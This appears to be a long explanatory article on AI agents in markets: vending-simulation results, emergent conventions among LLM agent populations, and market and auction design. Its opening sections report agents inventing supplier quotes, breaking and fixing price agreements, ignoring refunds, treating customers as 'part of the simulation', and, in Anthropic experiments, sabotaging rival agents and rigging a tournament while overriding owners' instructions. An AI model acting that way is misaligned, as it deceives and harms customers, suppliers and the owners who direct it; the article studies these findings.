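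Claude Opus 5 followed in July, competing against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), it invented quotes from competing suppliers and broke 11 truces with rivals, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi K3. TechFeed reports that after breaking one truce, Opus 5 did not tell Kimi K3 for a week, while both competitors undercut Kimi K3's prices. Without instructions to do so, Opus 5 also started a wholesale business and offered rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices.

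Sol also acted in bad faith. Reece (2026) quotes a TechCrunch account in which the agents were all buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, and once the others agreed, it charged $2.14. It gave up one cent of a 65-cent margin to become the cheapest seller.

### Did the misconduct pay?

The results so far don't show that the worst-behaved agent earns the most. Fable 5 finished last of the three models in its Arena runs, behind one that never agreed to fix prices. Sol paid customers $655 in refunds over six runs and still beat Opus 5, which paid $8.54. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund requests would save money and effort, with no clear penalty.

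It was right that refusing refunds saved money, but the saving was small. The difference between the two models' refunds comes to about $108 per run. TechFeed puts their final balances at about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3, so Opus 5 would have kept over 98% of its money if it had paid refunds at Sol's level. (TechRepublic presents a much higher figure for Opus 5, $11,182, as the result of this contest, but it comes from the single-player test.)

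A harmful habit can spread through a market even if it adds very little to profit, as long as owners choose agents by their total earnings. Opus 5 probably earned more than Kimi K3 because it ran the business better, but an owner who chose it for its higher final balance would also get its habit of ignoring refunds. Likewise, an owner who chose the trained sales models for their better pitches would also get their invented claims.

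### How much was the test's fault?

The instructions in these tests put heavy pressure on the agents. *Andon Labs*, a summary of the company's work for Anthropic, quotes the instructions from an earlier Arena test, which threatened to shut down underperforming agents. Such a threat weakens ordinary penalties, because an agent that expects to be shut down for finishing second has little reason to worry about a fine that would leave it third. According to TechRepublic, the agents in the Opus 5 test could report problems to management but always got the same automatic reply, that someone might or might not act on the report.

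Few real owners would threaten their software in this way, but many will ask it to make as much profit as possible. Pressure also can't explain why, in the same contest, GPT-5.5 turned down every price agreement while Fable 5 kept proposing them.

Clearer instructions would probably help. TechRepublic recommends telling agents not to make false claims, coordinate prices or refuse valid refunds, and cites a test of AI managers in which an explicit ban on coercion reduced the worst behaviour in every model tested. But El and Zou's models had instructions to be truthful and still invented some claims, so an owner should check an agent's behaviour as well as its instructions.

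A harder objection is that the agents may have known nobody would get hurt. Fable 5 reasoned in one run that it could skip a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 reports that the models were often aware they were being tested and didn't always put this into words. People who bankrupt their friends at Monopoly don't usually do the same in business, and these models may also behave differently when the harm is real.

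This awareness could bias a test in either direction, since a model may behave better than usual if it suspects a safety test and worse if it thinks it is playing a business game. TechFeed reports that Anthropic's tests had found less deceptive behaviour in Opus 5 than in other recent Claude models, days before Andon Labs published much less favourable results. Lukas Petersson, co-founder of Andon Labs, says nobody has established that models can reliably tell simulations from real businesses. If they can't, an agent might cheat real customers because it mistakes them for fictional ones.

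Andon Labs is now trying to avoid the problem by giving agents real businesses, including a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm (AI Engineer, 2026). Until these trials produce comparable figures, the simulations are decent evidence of what the agents can think of and will try in a game, but much weaker evidence of how often they would do the same to real people.

Newer models won't necessarily be more honest. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, because it more often followed instructions to say things it knew were false. In a market, owners who want their agents to lie would find it easier to get such a model to do so.

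### Cheating or hard bargaining?

Some of the conduct in these tests would be ordinary for a human trader. The table sorts the conduct by whether it deceives anyone and whether it would be illegal for a US firm. The legal answers are approximate because much depends on the details.

| Conduct | Deceptive? | Illegal? | Who loses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with rivals on a minimum price | No | Yes | Customers |
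| Inventing a product's features | Yes | Usually | Customers |
| Ignoring valid refund requests | Not necessarily | Often | Customers |
| Inventing a rival supplier's quote | Yes | Possibly, as fraud | The supplier |
| Agreeing to a minimum price, then undercutting it | Yes | The agreement is | The other sellers |
| Discounts for rivals that follow one's retail prices | No | Possibly | Customers |
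| Charging a desperate rival a high price for stock | No | Usually not | The rival |
| Matching a rival's price without an agreement | No | Usually not | Customers |

A count of bad acts can therefore be misleading. An honest agent that kept every price agreement would do more harm to the public than one that broke them. When Sol broke its agreement and charged $2.14, it deceived the other sellers, but its customers paid less than if it had kept its word. Some of Opus 5's 11 broken truces may have helped customers in the same way.

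The law also distinguishes between agreeing to fix prices and silently matching them, although both have much the same effect on customers. NeuronFeed describes a case in which Fable 5 refused in writing to join a cartel while privately planning to match its rivals' prices. Silent matching is usually legal, and a well-advised human manager might do the same, so it would be odd to treat the refusal as proof of bad character. But the case shows why an owner can't judge an agent's conduct from its messages alone.

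Invented price quotes are the strongest reason to treat agents differently from people. Human buyers also bluff about better offers, but a supplier who deals with a few of them can learn whom to believe. If thousands of owners use agents that run on the same model, and those agents invent a rival quote in every negotiation, suppliers will learn to ignore such claims from any agent using that model. An owner who has a better offer would then find it harder to get a discount.

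## What rules do agents make among themselves?

Agents that deal with one another often enough may develop many rules that nobody wrote. For example, suppliers could come to ignore every claim of a better offer elsewhere.

A convention is a rule that each party follows because the others do. If most agents write the day before the month in delivery dates, a new agent does best to do the same, because the others would misread anything else. Month first would have worked equally well if everyone had started that way. A norm is a rule backed by rewards or punishments, as when agents refuse to deal with a seller that went back on an agreed price. A market designer can also impose a rule, for instance by rejecting orders with the date in the wrong format. *Emergence of linguistic conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning* gives the everyday examples of a dress code imposed by a company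 and the habit of greeting friends with a handshake, which arose more spontaneously.

*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) defines norms by behaviour alone, because nobody can see whether an agent feels obliged to follow a rule. It proposes three tests: whether behaviour in the group becomes more uniform, whether the pattern disappears if the agents can no longer reward or punish one another, and whether similar groups sometimes settle on different patterns.

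The last test rules out behaviour that competition forces on everyone. Trading firms, for example, race to react to prices first. A dedicated cable cut the round trip between Chicago and New York from 16 to 13 milliseconds, and microwave links then cut it to 8.5. No group of firms settles on a slower pace, because the first to speed up would take the profits. By contrast, a survey of over 300 villages in India found that almost all sharecroppers in a village divided the crop on the same terms, but the terms differed between villages with similar soil and rainfall.

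### Agreeing on a letter

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested whether language models form conventions without central instructions. In the main experiment, 24 agents built on one model played a naming game. A program repeatedly paired two agents at random, and each picked a letter from a list of ten. If the letters matched, both gained 100 points; otherwise, both lost 50. Each agent saw the results of its last five meetings and tried to maximise its own points. Nobody told the agents they belonged to a group, and nothing rewarded the group for agreeing.

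The groups still agreed on one letter, and with three of the four models they had done so by about round 15. A round is long enough for the average agent to play at least once. Groups of 200 also reached agreement.

A small lead tends to grow because of the scoring. If a share *x* of the others play M, an agent that plays M can expect 100*x* − 50(1 − *x*) = 150*x* − 50 points. This expected score rises with *x*, so the most common letter is always the best choice.

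The groups favoured some letters over others even when single agents had no preference, so an owner who tested one agent on its own would not see the bias. Given only Q and M, agents built on Llama 3.1 opened with M 50.8% of the time, which is indistinguishable from a coin flip. The bias appeared after two failed meetings. Agents that had tried M and then Q went back to M 85% of the time, while agents that had tried Q and then M went back to Q only 45% of the time. By the third meeting, agents chose M about 56% of the time. At that point, M earns 34 points on average and Q earns 16, so M's lead grows.

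### How few agents can overturn a convention?

Once a group had agreed on a letter, Flint Ashery and colleagues introduced agents that always used the other one. The share of these committed agents needed to convert the rest ranged from 2% (one agent in a group of 48) to a majority of 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group had started with. A similar experiment with people found a threshold of 25%.

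A minority can change a group's convention more easily when the other agents have short memories. Suppose 25% of the group is committed to a new letter and always uses it, while each ordinary agent copies whatever most of its last five partners did. By chance, about 10% of the ordinary agents will have met the new letter in at least three of their last five meetings. They switch, which raises the letter's share of the group to 33%. More agents then meet it often enough to switch, and its share rises to 40%, 49%, 61% and eventually 100%. Under this simple rule, the new letter takes over only if at least about 17% of the group is committed to it. A model's bias towards one letter raises or lowers this tipping point.

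How well connected the committed agents are also matters. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated 10,000 agents in a network where a few had many partners and most had few. The median tipping point was 3% when the committed agents were the best connected, 16% when they were chosen at random, and 35% when they were the least connected. In a market, the best-connected agents would probably belong to large retailers or platforms. A few of these agents could change a convention more easily than a much larger number of agents belonging to small shops.

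### Did the agents invent anything?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025) argue in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* that the agents may only have repeated what was in their training data. The researchers gave the game's rules to 14 models. Most identified it as a coordination game and answered correctly that the best move after a match was to make the same choice again. Many also predicted that the players would converge.

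Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, asked models whether the game involved one opponent or a whole population, and every answer was one opponent. Agents that believed this and stuck to their first successful letter would have prevented the group from agreeing, since different pairs start with different letters. A memorised script also can't explain why a committed minority could change the outcome.

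The reply is convincing about the group's behaviour, though the models' training text surely helped them play. For a market, it makes little difference whether agents discover conventions or recall from training how conventions work. The difference would matter more in a situation unlike anything in the training text, which the naming game can't test.

Agreement is less certain when agents deal only with a few regular partners. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) ran the game 432 times with 16 agents built on Gemini 2.0 Flash, each with three fixed partners. In tightly clustered networks, several rival conventions tended to survive. The agents mostly picked the letter they expected their partner to pick, based on recent meetings, rather than the one that had earned them the most.

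In large groups, the convention may be fixed in advance. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) used pairs of words instead of letters. Groups could strengthen a single agent's preference, reverse it, or create one where there was none. Above a certain size, every group that agreed chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Given "her" and "his", groups built on two of the models favoured "her" and groups built on the other two favoured "his", although single agents differed very little.

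Anagnou and Salge conclude that such a pattern no longer counts as a norm, because similar groups can't settle on anything else. So in a large market where every agent runs the same model, the model's provider may in effect choose the convention without knowing it. These experiments used models that are now old, but *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) found a related effect in three newer ones, including GPT-5 mini. The majority opinion influenced agents at least as strongly in large groups as in small ones, across sizes from 20 to 500 agents.

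### Agents that punish

Agents can also enforce rules, with mixed results. Anagnou and Salge describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2025) in which 12 agents decided how much to give one another. The more successful half survived each game, and new agents learned from the survivors' advice. Over ten generations, giving rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among those built on GPT-4o. When agents could spend resources to punish one another, the Claude agents did so sparingly and scored somewhat higher. Agents built on Gemini 1.5 Flash punished so much that they lost resources.

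Punishment can also protect bad behaviour. In another experiment, by Horiguchi and colleagues (2024), the instructions made agents bold and vengeful. In two of ten runs, nearly all the agents cheated, and they punished anyone who punished cheating.

### Three agents and one program

In the naming game, all agents share the goal of agreeing, and no letter is better than another. Lee and colleagues note that the agents were otherwise alike and had few individual goals. Anthropic studied the opposite case in its August 2026 experiments, where agents had instructions that could not all be carried out.

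Three copies of one Claude model each had their own computer, and a fourth computer ran a Python program. Each agent had to rewrite that program in a different language (Rust, Go or TypeScript). At first, none knew that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes per model.

Every model Anthropic tested quickly assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose. The agents shut down each other's work, locked rivals out and disguised what they were doing. The table shows how an episode could end. The last column is an inference from the set-up, because Anthropic didn't measure what owners got.

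| Ending | What the agents did | Owners who got their language |
|---|---|---|
| Force | One locked the others out | One at most |
| Passivity | All but one gave up | One at most |
| Truce by standing down | All stopped, often asking a person to decide | None until someone decides |
| Truce by contest | All accepted a test, and the losers withdrew | One |
| Not settled | They were still in conflict after four hours | None reliably |

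Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its episodes (about 118 of 120). Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In many of the truces, agents apologised, removed their harmful code and explained the conflict.

The 98% measures how fights ended, and Anthropic also counted as truces the episodes in which Mythos 5 agents first locked the others out and then reversed it. The figure doesn't measure how often agents fight in practice. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), an independent commentary, points out that the researchers created the conflict and gave the agents the system privileges they used against one another. Anthropic says something it saw in real use inspired the experiment, but gives no details.

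### The tournament

In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents held a tournament in which they would test the program's performance in all three languages and the winner would keep control of the code. In the episode that Anthropic describes, the Rust agent privately expected Rust to win and called its own proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled". It looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". Rust won, and the other two agents graciously gave up the code, which meant abandoning their owners' instructions.

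Nobody has to cheat for such a contest to be unfair. Suppose the three versions score as follows, out of ten:

| Criterion | Rust | Go | TypeScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | **10** | 8 | 5 |
| Ease of making changes | 5 | 8 | **9** |
| Average of the two | 7.5 | **8** | 7 |

Each criterion is reasonable but produces a different winner, so whoever proposes the rule can decide the result even when every measurement is honest. The same could happen if sellers' agents had to agree on who gets the top place in a list. A seller with a nearby warehouse would suggest ranking by delivery time, and one with low costs would suggest ranking by price. To protect themselves, the others have to notice the bias and then propose their own criteria or insist that someone with no stake choose.

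Under the truce, two owners also didn't get what they had asked for. This was partly unavoidable, because the program could end up in only one language. But an owner may have wanted TypeScript because its staff knew it, and probably wouldn't have agreed to choose a language by speed. The agents made a decision that belonged to the owners. If agents instead agree to stop work and ask a person, the decision stays with the owners, though this takes longer.

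The losers of the tournament got nothing, but losing owners could get something in return. *Virtual Agent Economies* gives a hypothetical example in which two travellers' agents want the same accommodation on the same date. One agent gives way and receives a payment from the other, which it can spend on something its owner wants more.

Cooperation between agents can also hurt outsiders. When Anthropic's selling agents agreed on minimum prices, this benefited their owners at their customers' expense.

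### What makes people keep to rules

A person who breaks a deal may lose future business, be sued, or have to face the other party again. According to Anthropic, agents face none of these consequences, because they have no reputation to protect, cannot go to court, and deal with others who won't remember them. They were trained on a lot of text about how these consequences work among people, but that doesn't give them the same reasons to behave well.

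An agent's reputation lasts only as long as others can identify the agent. Suppose an agent gains $10 by breaking a deal, then loses $1 a day for as long as others recognize it, because they trust it less. If there is a chance *q* each day that they stop recognizing it, its expected loss is (1 − *q*)/*q* dollars, so breaking the deal is profitable on average when *q* is above 1/11. *q* could easily be that high, because an owner can copy an agent, rename it or erase its memory in seconds. Ratings and identity checks can lower *q*, but a market designer usually has to provide them.

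Although agents lack reputations, a shop that owns one has a name and an address, and a customer who can trace the agent back to the shop can complain or sue. The lack of reputations matters most when nobody can tell who owns the agents.

Models sometimes act as if their reputation mattered. Anagnou and Salge cite an experiment by Bito and colleagues (2026) in which models voted in simulated meetings after hearing others argue for the opposite choice. They went along with the others more often when the vote was public, when it would count in a performance review, or when they would keep working with the same colleagues. Five of the six models conformed in this way. This suggests that social pressure can influence agents, but it doesn't show that such pressure would make them honest. Anagnou and Salge also warn that an agent may apologise and promise to change when punished, then carry on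 as before.

### Planned and unplanned economies

*Virtual Agent Economies* sorts agent markets by whether somebody designed them or they grew as people adopted agents, and by how easily events inside them affect the ordinary economy and vice versa. A pricing simulation is planned and closed. Project Deal was planned but open, since people exchanged real goods. Agents that shop across the web are forming an unplanned, open market, and the paper argues that this will probably become the normal case unless someone intervenes.

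Failures in an open market can spread beyond it. The paper cites the "flash crash" of 2010, when fast trading programs are thought to have turned a fall in share prices into a sudden collapse. If shopping and supply agents reacted to one another at similar speed, a mistake could empty warehouses before a person noticed. A planned market could limit the damage by giving agents their own currency and requiring human checks when they exchange it for ordinary money. But these barriers also slow useful trade, and a completely closed market would be useless to its owners because nothing bought there could leave it.

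No single firm controls how open the whole economy is. Each firm gains by letting its agents deal with outside customers, while everyone shares the risk of a crash. Conventions like a shared letter last because an agent that breaks them does worse. A limit on dealing with outsiders would instead reward whoever broke it first, as a limit on requests would have done among the agents that flooded a shared job queue. Agents are unlikely to settle on such limits without a way to punish violators.

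## How much can the designer of a market control?

A market designer can impose limits that agents would never settle on by themselves. The designer can't program the agents, though, so it has to predict how they and their owners will respond to each rule.

Mechanism design is the part of economics that deals with this problem. A mechanism is a set of market rules that turns the agents' messages or bids into an outcome and payments. The designer works out which equilibrium the agents would reach under each possible mechanism, and judges the mechanism by that equilibrium. For example, if a shopping site orders every seller to match the lowest price on the site, the rule discourages price cuts, just as price-matching software does, even though it sounds good for customers.

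### Asking owners for the truth

The best outcome often depends on facts that only the owners know. For example, a booking site that wants to give its last room to the traveller who values it most has to find out how much each traveller values it, and travellers may not want to say. A mechanism is truthful if each owner does best by reporting its private information honestly. In the strongest version, such as a second-price auction, this is true whatever the others report, while in a weaker version it is true as long as the others are honest too.

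According to the revelation principle, any result that a mechanism produces in equilibrium is also the result of some truthful mechanism. Suppose two travellers bid for a room in a first-price auction, and each values it at an amount equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $200. In equilibrium, both bid half their value. If the rival does this, a bid of *b* dollars (up to $100) wins with probability *b*/100, so a traveller with value *v* earns (*v* − *b*) × *b*/100 on average, which is greatest at *b* = *v*/2.

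Now the site changes the rules so that it asks travellers for their values and bids half of whatever they report. A traveller who values the room at $160 wants to bid $80, and can do so by reporting $160. Travellers now do best by reporting their true values, and the same traveller wins at the same price as before.

This lets the designer ignore every mechanism that isn't truthful, which makes the search much easier. It also helps economists prove that some goals are impossible. When a buyer and a seller each name one price and trade halfway between, they miss about 16% of the possible surplus. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no rules can make every worthwhile trade of this kind happen, unless an outsider adds money or someone has to trade at a loss. In the example with limits between $0 and $100, the halfway rule captures as much surplus as any rule could.

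Owners also have to believe that the designer will use their reports only as promised. A booking site that learned a traveller would pay $160 could charge $159.

### A mediator for the prisoner's dilemma

Parkes and Wellman show how a mediator can make cooperation an equilibrium without fining anyone. Besides cooperating or defecting in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each agent can now authorise a mediator to choose for it. If both agents do this, the mediator cooperates for both. If only one does, the mediator defects on that agent's behalf.

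| | B authorises | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A authorises** | 4, 4 | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **A cooperates** | 0, 6 | 4, 4 | 0, 6 |
| **A defects** | 1, 1 | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B authorises the mediator, A gets 4 by doing the same, 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. If B defects or cooperates, A gets the same payoff from authorising the mediator as from defecting. Authorising is therefore never worse than the alternatives. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because an agent whose opponent defects gets 1 whether it defects or authorises the mediator, but neither agent risks anything by authorising it instead.

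Once an agent authorises the mediator, the mediator must have exclusive control of that agent's move. If B could authorise the mediator and then secretly defect, B would get 6 and A would get 0. Both owners also have to trust the mediator to follow its rule. The mediator doesn't need the power to punish or access to anyone's source code.

If the players are rival shops keeping their prices high, though, such a mediator is running a cartel.

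### How search engines came to bid for their advertisers

Advertising auctions are the best-known case of a designer changing its rules because of how software responded to them. In the late 1990s, the search engine GoTo, later called Overture, began selling places beside its search results. Advertisers bid a price per click, the highest bidder got the top place, and each paid what it had bid. Advertisers could change their bids at any time, and many used software to do it.

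An example by the economists Benjamin Edelman, Michael Ostrovsky and Michael Schwarz (2007) shows how bids can keep cycling. The top ad slot gets 200 clicks an hour and the lower slot gets 100. Advertisers A, B and C value a click at $10, $4 and $2. B bids $2.01 to be sure of beating C, so A bids $2.02 for the top slot. B answers with $2.03, A with $2.04, and so on. Once the top slot costs about $3 a click, B would earn more by going back to $2.01 and taking the lower slot. A then drops to $2.02 and the bids start rising again.

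In 2002, Google adopted a rule under which each advertiser pays the bid of the one just below it, though Google also took account of how often people clicked on each advert. If a click is worth $10 to A, $4 to B and $2 to C, and all three bid those values, A pays $4 a click for the top slot and B pays $2 for the lower one. With 200 clicks an hour in the top slot and 100 in the lower, A earns 200 × $6 = $1,200 an hour, compared with 100 × $8 = $800 if it took the lower slot. B would have to pay $10 a click to overtake A, which is more than a click is worth to B. No advertiser gains by changing its bid, so the bidding software has no reason to keep adjusting bids.

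This rule resembles a second-price auction, but it isn't truthful, meaning that bidders can sometimes gain by not bidding their true value. If the lower slot got 180 clicks an hour, A would earn 180 × $8 = $1,440 there, so it would do better to bid less than B. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism is truthful. It charges each bidder for the harm its presence does to the others. If the lower slot gets 100 clicks, A's presence moves B down from the top slot, so B loses 100 clicks worth $4 each, and pushes C out of the lower slot, so C loses 100 clicks worth $2 each. A therefore pays $600 an hour, compared with $800 under Google's rule.

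Later, the platforms began running the bidding software themselves. An advertiser states a budget and a goal, such as a maximum cost per sale, and the search engine's algorithms do the bidding. In the Harvard SEAS interview, Parkes describes this as the revelation principle in operation. It works like the booking site that bids half of what a traveller reports. However, the company selling the advertising space then decides how much its customers bid for it. Advertisers may also have reason to misreport, since a false value can earn them more when a learning agent does the bidding.

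### Ways to steer the choice of agents

A designer can also intervene before the agents meet, when owners choose which agents to use. Madmon and Tennenholtz describe several ways to do this, including bans. In their contract example, both owners choose cheap models and Owner 2 adds a tool for looking up market prices, so each earns 3.90. If the platform forbids the tool, both still choose cheap models, but their combined earnings rise from 7.80 to 8.47.

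Only Owner 1 gains from the ban, while Owner 2 ends up 0.05 points worse off. A payment of 0.1 points from Owner 1 to Owner 2 would leave both better off than before the ban. The designer also doesn't need a complete ban, because any fee above 0.05 points for using the tool would make Owner 2 give it up.

In Madmon and Tennenholtz's next example, two agents negotiate. Owner 1 has a powerful model and prefers ordinary language, while Owner 2 has a limited model and prefers structured messages. If the agents use different formats, they misunderstand each other and both lose.

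| | Owner 2: language | Owner 2: structured |
|---|---|---|
| **Owner 1: language** | 5, 3 | −2, −2 |
| **Owner 1: structured** | −2, −2 | 3, 5 |

The game has two equilibria in which both owners use the same format, one for each format. In a third equilibrium, both owners choose at random, end up with different formats about half the time, and earn a total of 1.83 instead of 8.

The designer can get both owners to choose language by promising Owner 1 a bonus of 6 if it chooses language and Owner 2 chooses structured messages. Owner 1 would then get 4 in that case instead of −2, so language is its best choice whatever Owner 2 does. Owner 2 can work this out, so it chooses language too, and the designer never has to pay the bonus. The owners couldn't profit by choosing differently on purpose to collect the bonus, because together they would get 4 − 2 = 2 instead of 8.

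The promise costs nothing only if Owner 2 never makes a mistake, but learning agents occasionally try unpromising actions. If Owner 2's side tried the structured format in 5% of rounds, the designer would pay out an average of 0.3 per round.

The promise also favours Owner 1, who gets 5 while Owner 2 gets 3. The designer can avoid this with a shared random signal, for example by tossing a coin and recommending language to both owners on heads and structured messages on tails. Neither gains by ignoring the recommendation, because the other will follow it and a mismatch gives −2. Each averages 4, and the total is still 8. Economists call this a correlated equilibrium. It is stricter than the coarse correlated equilibrium that no-regret learners approach, because no owner wants to deviate even after hearing its recommendation. The split is fair only on average, so if the owners build their agents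 once and keep them for years, one of them gets 3 the whole time.

The designer can also influence owners by choosing what to tell them. A platform often knows more about its users than agent developers do. Madmon and Tennenholtz consider a platform that wants agents to suit its users without all being the same. The platform can give each developer a slightly different account of what users like, with errors that cancel out across developers.

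| Tool | What the designer needs |
|---|---|
| Ban | Control over what agents may use, and a way to detect violations |
| Promised payment | Money, a reputation for paying, and a record of who chose what |
| Shared random signal | A signal that both owners see and believe to be random |
| Selective information | Better data than the owners have, and their trust |

The ban on the price tool would be hard to enforce, since an agent could look up market prices elsewhere before it visited the platform. A designer could also easily abuse the power to ban. The argument for banning the tool is that, in the model, it mostly shifts money from one owner to the other. A platform that sold its own goods would want to keep its customers' agents from knowing market prices, and it could use the same argument.

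Madmon and Tennenholtz accept that markets sometimes correct themselves and that a clumsy intervention can do more harm than good. They also note that a ban can hurt parties outside the game, such as the company that makes the tool. They therefore want researchers to work out when mediation is worthwhile. A real designer would also have to estimate the payoffs to know whether banning the tool helps.

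### Which auction works best against learning agents?

The theory so far assumes that agents reach the equilibrium the designer has in mind. *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (Banchio and Skrzypacz, 2022) tests what happens when agents have to learn, using Q-learning agents that bid against each other repeatedly. The agents ended up bidding well below what the item was worth to them in first-price auctions, much like sellers who tacitly collude, but not in second-price auctions.

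The difference comes from how an agent responds to a rival's low bid. In a first-price auction, the cheapest way to win is to bid one step above the rival, so an agent does best by bidding low when its rival does. This makes it easy for both to return to low bids after a period of experimenting. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the rival's bid instead of its own, so an agent has no reason to lower its bid when its rival does.

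When Google switched its display advertising market to first-price auctions in 2019, it also began telling bidders the lowest bid that would have won. Banchio and Skrzypacz found that this information makes bidding more competitive, because an agent can use it to calculate what its other bids would have earned. Knowing what other choices would have earned also brought prices down when the agents were sellers setting prices.

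Later work suggests that these results depend heavily on the agents. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) repeated the experiment with two bidders who should both bid 0.90 or 0.95 in a first-price auction. Whether they colluded depended on their starting estimates. In the original experiment, every estimate started at the total an agent would collect by winning an item worth 1 for free in every round forever.

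*Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) compared several kinds of bidding software. With simple Q-learning agents, the auction format made almost no difference to revenue. Second-price auctions raised more than first-price auctions with contextual bandits (learning algorithms that use information about each auction), but less with software that adjusts bids to make a budget last. Kolumbus and Nisan studied another kind of agent, which uses multiplicative weights.

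| Bidding software | Format that raised more revenue | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, very high starting estimates | Second-price | Banchio and Skrzypacz |
| Q-learning, wider tests | Hardly any difference | *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* |
| Contextual bandits | Second-price | *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* |
| Budget-pacing software | First-price | *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* |
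| Multiplicative weights | First-price | Kolumbus and Nisan |

A designer therefore can't pick the better format without knowing what software the bidders use, and bidders can change their software at any time. Truthful rules don't solve this problem. In Kolumbus and Nisan's second-price auction, bidding the true value was never a mistake, but the losing agent still didn't learn to do it. Parkes says in the interview that AI will probably never be perfectly rational in many complex settings and may need its own economic theories to guide the design of rules.

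### Steering buyers towards cheaper sellers

Platforms can also respond to collusion by choosing which sellers customers see. In *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (2023), Justin Johnson, Andrew Rhodes and Matthijs Wildenbeest tested this on sellers that set prices with Q-learning. They found that rules such as showing only the cheapest offers can help customers, but that disrupting collusion may require the platform to consider sellers' past prices and treat sellers unequally.

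Suppose two shops on a site sell the same kettle at a high price and each earn $5 a day. If the site shows only the cheaper offer, a shop that cuts its price slightly earns nearly $10 today. But if its rival retaliates tomorrow and prices collapse, it loses its usual $5 a day from then on. The site's rule increases both the gain from cutting the price and the loss from a price war, because a shop that charges more than its rival gets no customers.

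Now suppose a shop that wins the top place by cutting its price keeps it until a rival undercuts it by a wide margin. A rival can no longer win the customers back with a slightly lower price. The shop that cut first can expect to earn close to $10 a day for some time, so the threat of a price war deters it much less. Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest found that rules like this lowered prices even where the algorithms otherwise colluded strongly.

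The platform can apply this rule without knowing the sellers' costs or proving that they colluded, which is a great advantage when they never communicated. The drawback is that customers see fewer products, which matters little for identical kettles but more for hotel rooms. The rule also treats two shops with the same price differently, so the one in second place may reasonably complain.

These tests used Q-learning sellers. Language models respond to their instructions and their knowledge of markets, so they might react differently to the same rule. For example, they might recognise that it targets collusion and agree to take turns in the top place.

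### False names and discarded identities

Market designers usually assume that they can count the participants. But an owner can run many agents at almost no cost, and some auction rules that make honest bidding the best strategy for a fixed set of bidders no longer do so when one bidder can pretend to be several.

Suppose a hotel auctions two rooms under the rule that each bidder pays for the harm it does to the others. A family would pay $200 for the pair and has no use for just one room. Another traveller would pay $120 for the pair. If both bid honestly, the family wins and pays $120. But the traveller could outbid the family by sending two agents under different names, each bidding $200 for one room. Without the first agent, the other bidders could get at most $200 of reported value from the rooms. With it, they still get $200, because the second agent wins a room, so the first appears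 to do no harm and pays nothing. The same is true of the second agent, so the traveller gets both rooms free.

Makoto Yokoo, Yuko Sakurai and Shigeo Matsubara (2004) proved that, under ordinary conditions, no auction of several items can both prevent bidders from gaining by using false names and always give the items to those who value them most. The designer therefore has to give up some efficiency or find out who is behind each agent.

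Shahidi and colleagues describe two approaches to identity. A platform can require everyone to log in and exclude those who misbehave, but a person it bans can open another account. A system open to everyone can instead verify that each account belongs to a different human, as the World Foundation does by scanning irises. Such a system can protect privacy, but it is of limited use until a great many people join.

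Identity also matters after a trade, since an agent can escape a bad review by returning under a new name. If cheating gains an agent $10, the designer could require a $10 deposit from every new account and keep it if the agent cheats. It could also show new accounts to fewer customers until they have a record of honest sales, so that starting again costs at least $10 in lost business. Either way, honest newcomers bear part of the cost. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick (2001) showed that this is hard to avoid when names are free, because cheats who have just changed their names benefit from any policy that favors newcomers.

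Fees can also discourage agents from flooding a market. Shahidi and colleagues cite a service from the internet company Cloudflare that lets websites charge software for each visit. At a hundredth of a cent per request, the 2.4 million requests that flooded Anthropic's shared job queue would have cost $240, while an agent that made one request would have paid only a hundredth of a cent. Like any penalty, the fee works only if it counts against the agent's goal or its owner watches the bill.

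### When owners can go elsewhere

A strict market can lose participants to a laxer one. In the contract example, Owner 2 would prefer a platform that allowed its tool, but Owner 1 does much better under the ban and would refuse to follow. Owner 2 can't bargain alone. A platform can keep strict rules if the people those rules protect are the ones everyone else wants to trade with.

The same reasoning applies to steering. Sellers dislike a rule that pushes prices down, but they may put up with it on a platform that has most of the customers. A smaller platform might lose its sellers. Large platforms therefore have more power to protect customers or exploit them.

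Some harms fall on people outside the market, as when a crash among agents spreads to the wider economy. In these cases, neither side of the market has a reason to choose the stricter platform.

### What does the designer want?

So far the designer has mostly wanted the largest total gain. Real designers are often companies, and the rules that maximise their revenue can prevent good trades by design. Suppose an empty hotel room costs nothing to fill, and the one interested traveller is equally likely to value it at anything from $0 to $200. Always giving the traveller the room would create an average surplus of $100. A hotel that wants the most revenue charges $100, which leaves the room empty half the time and reduces the average surplus to $75.

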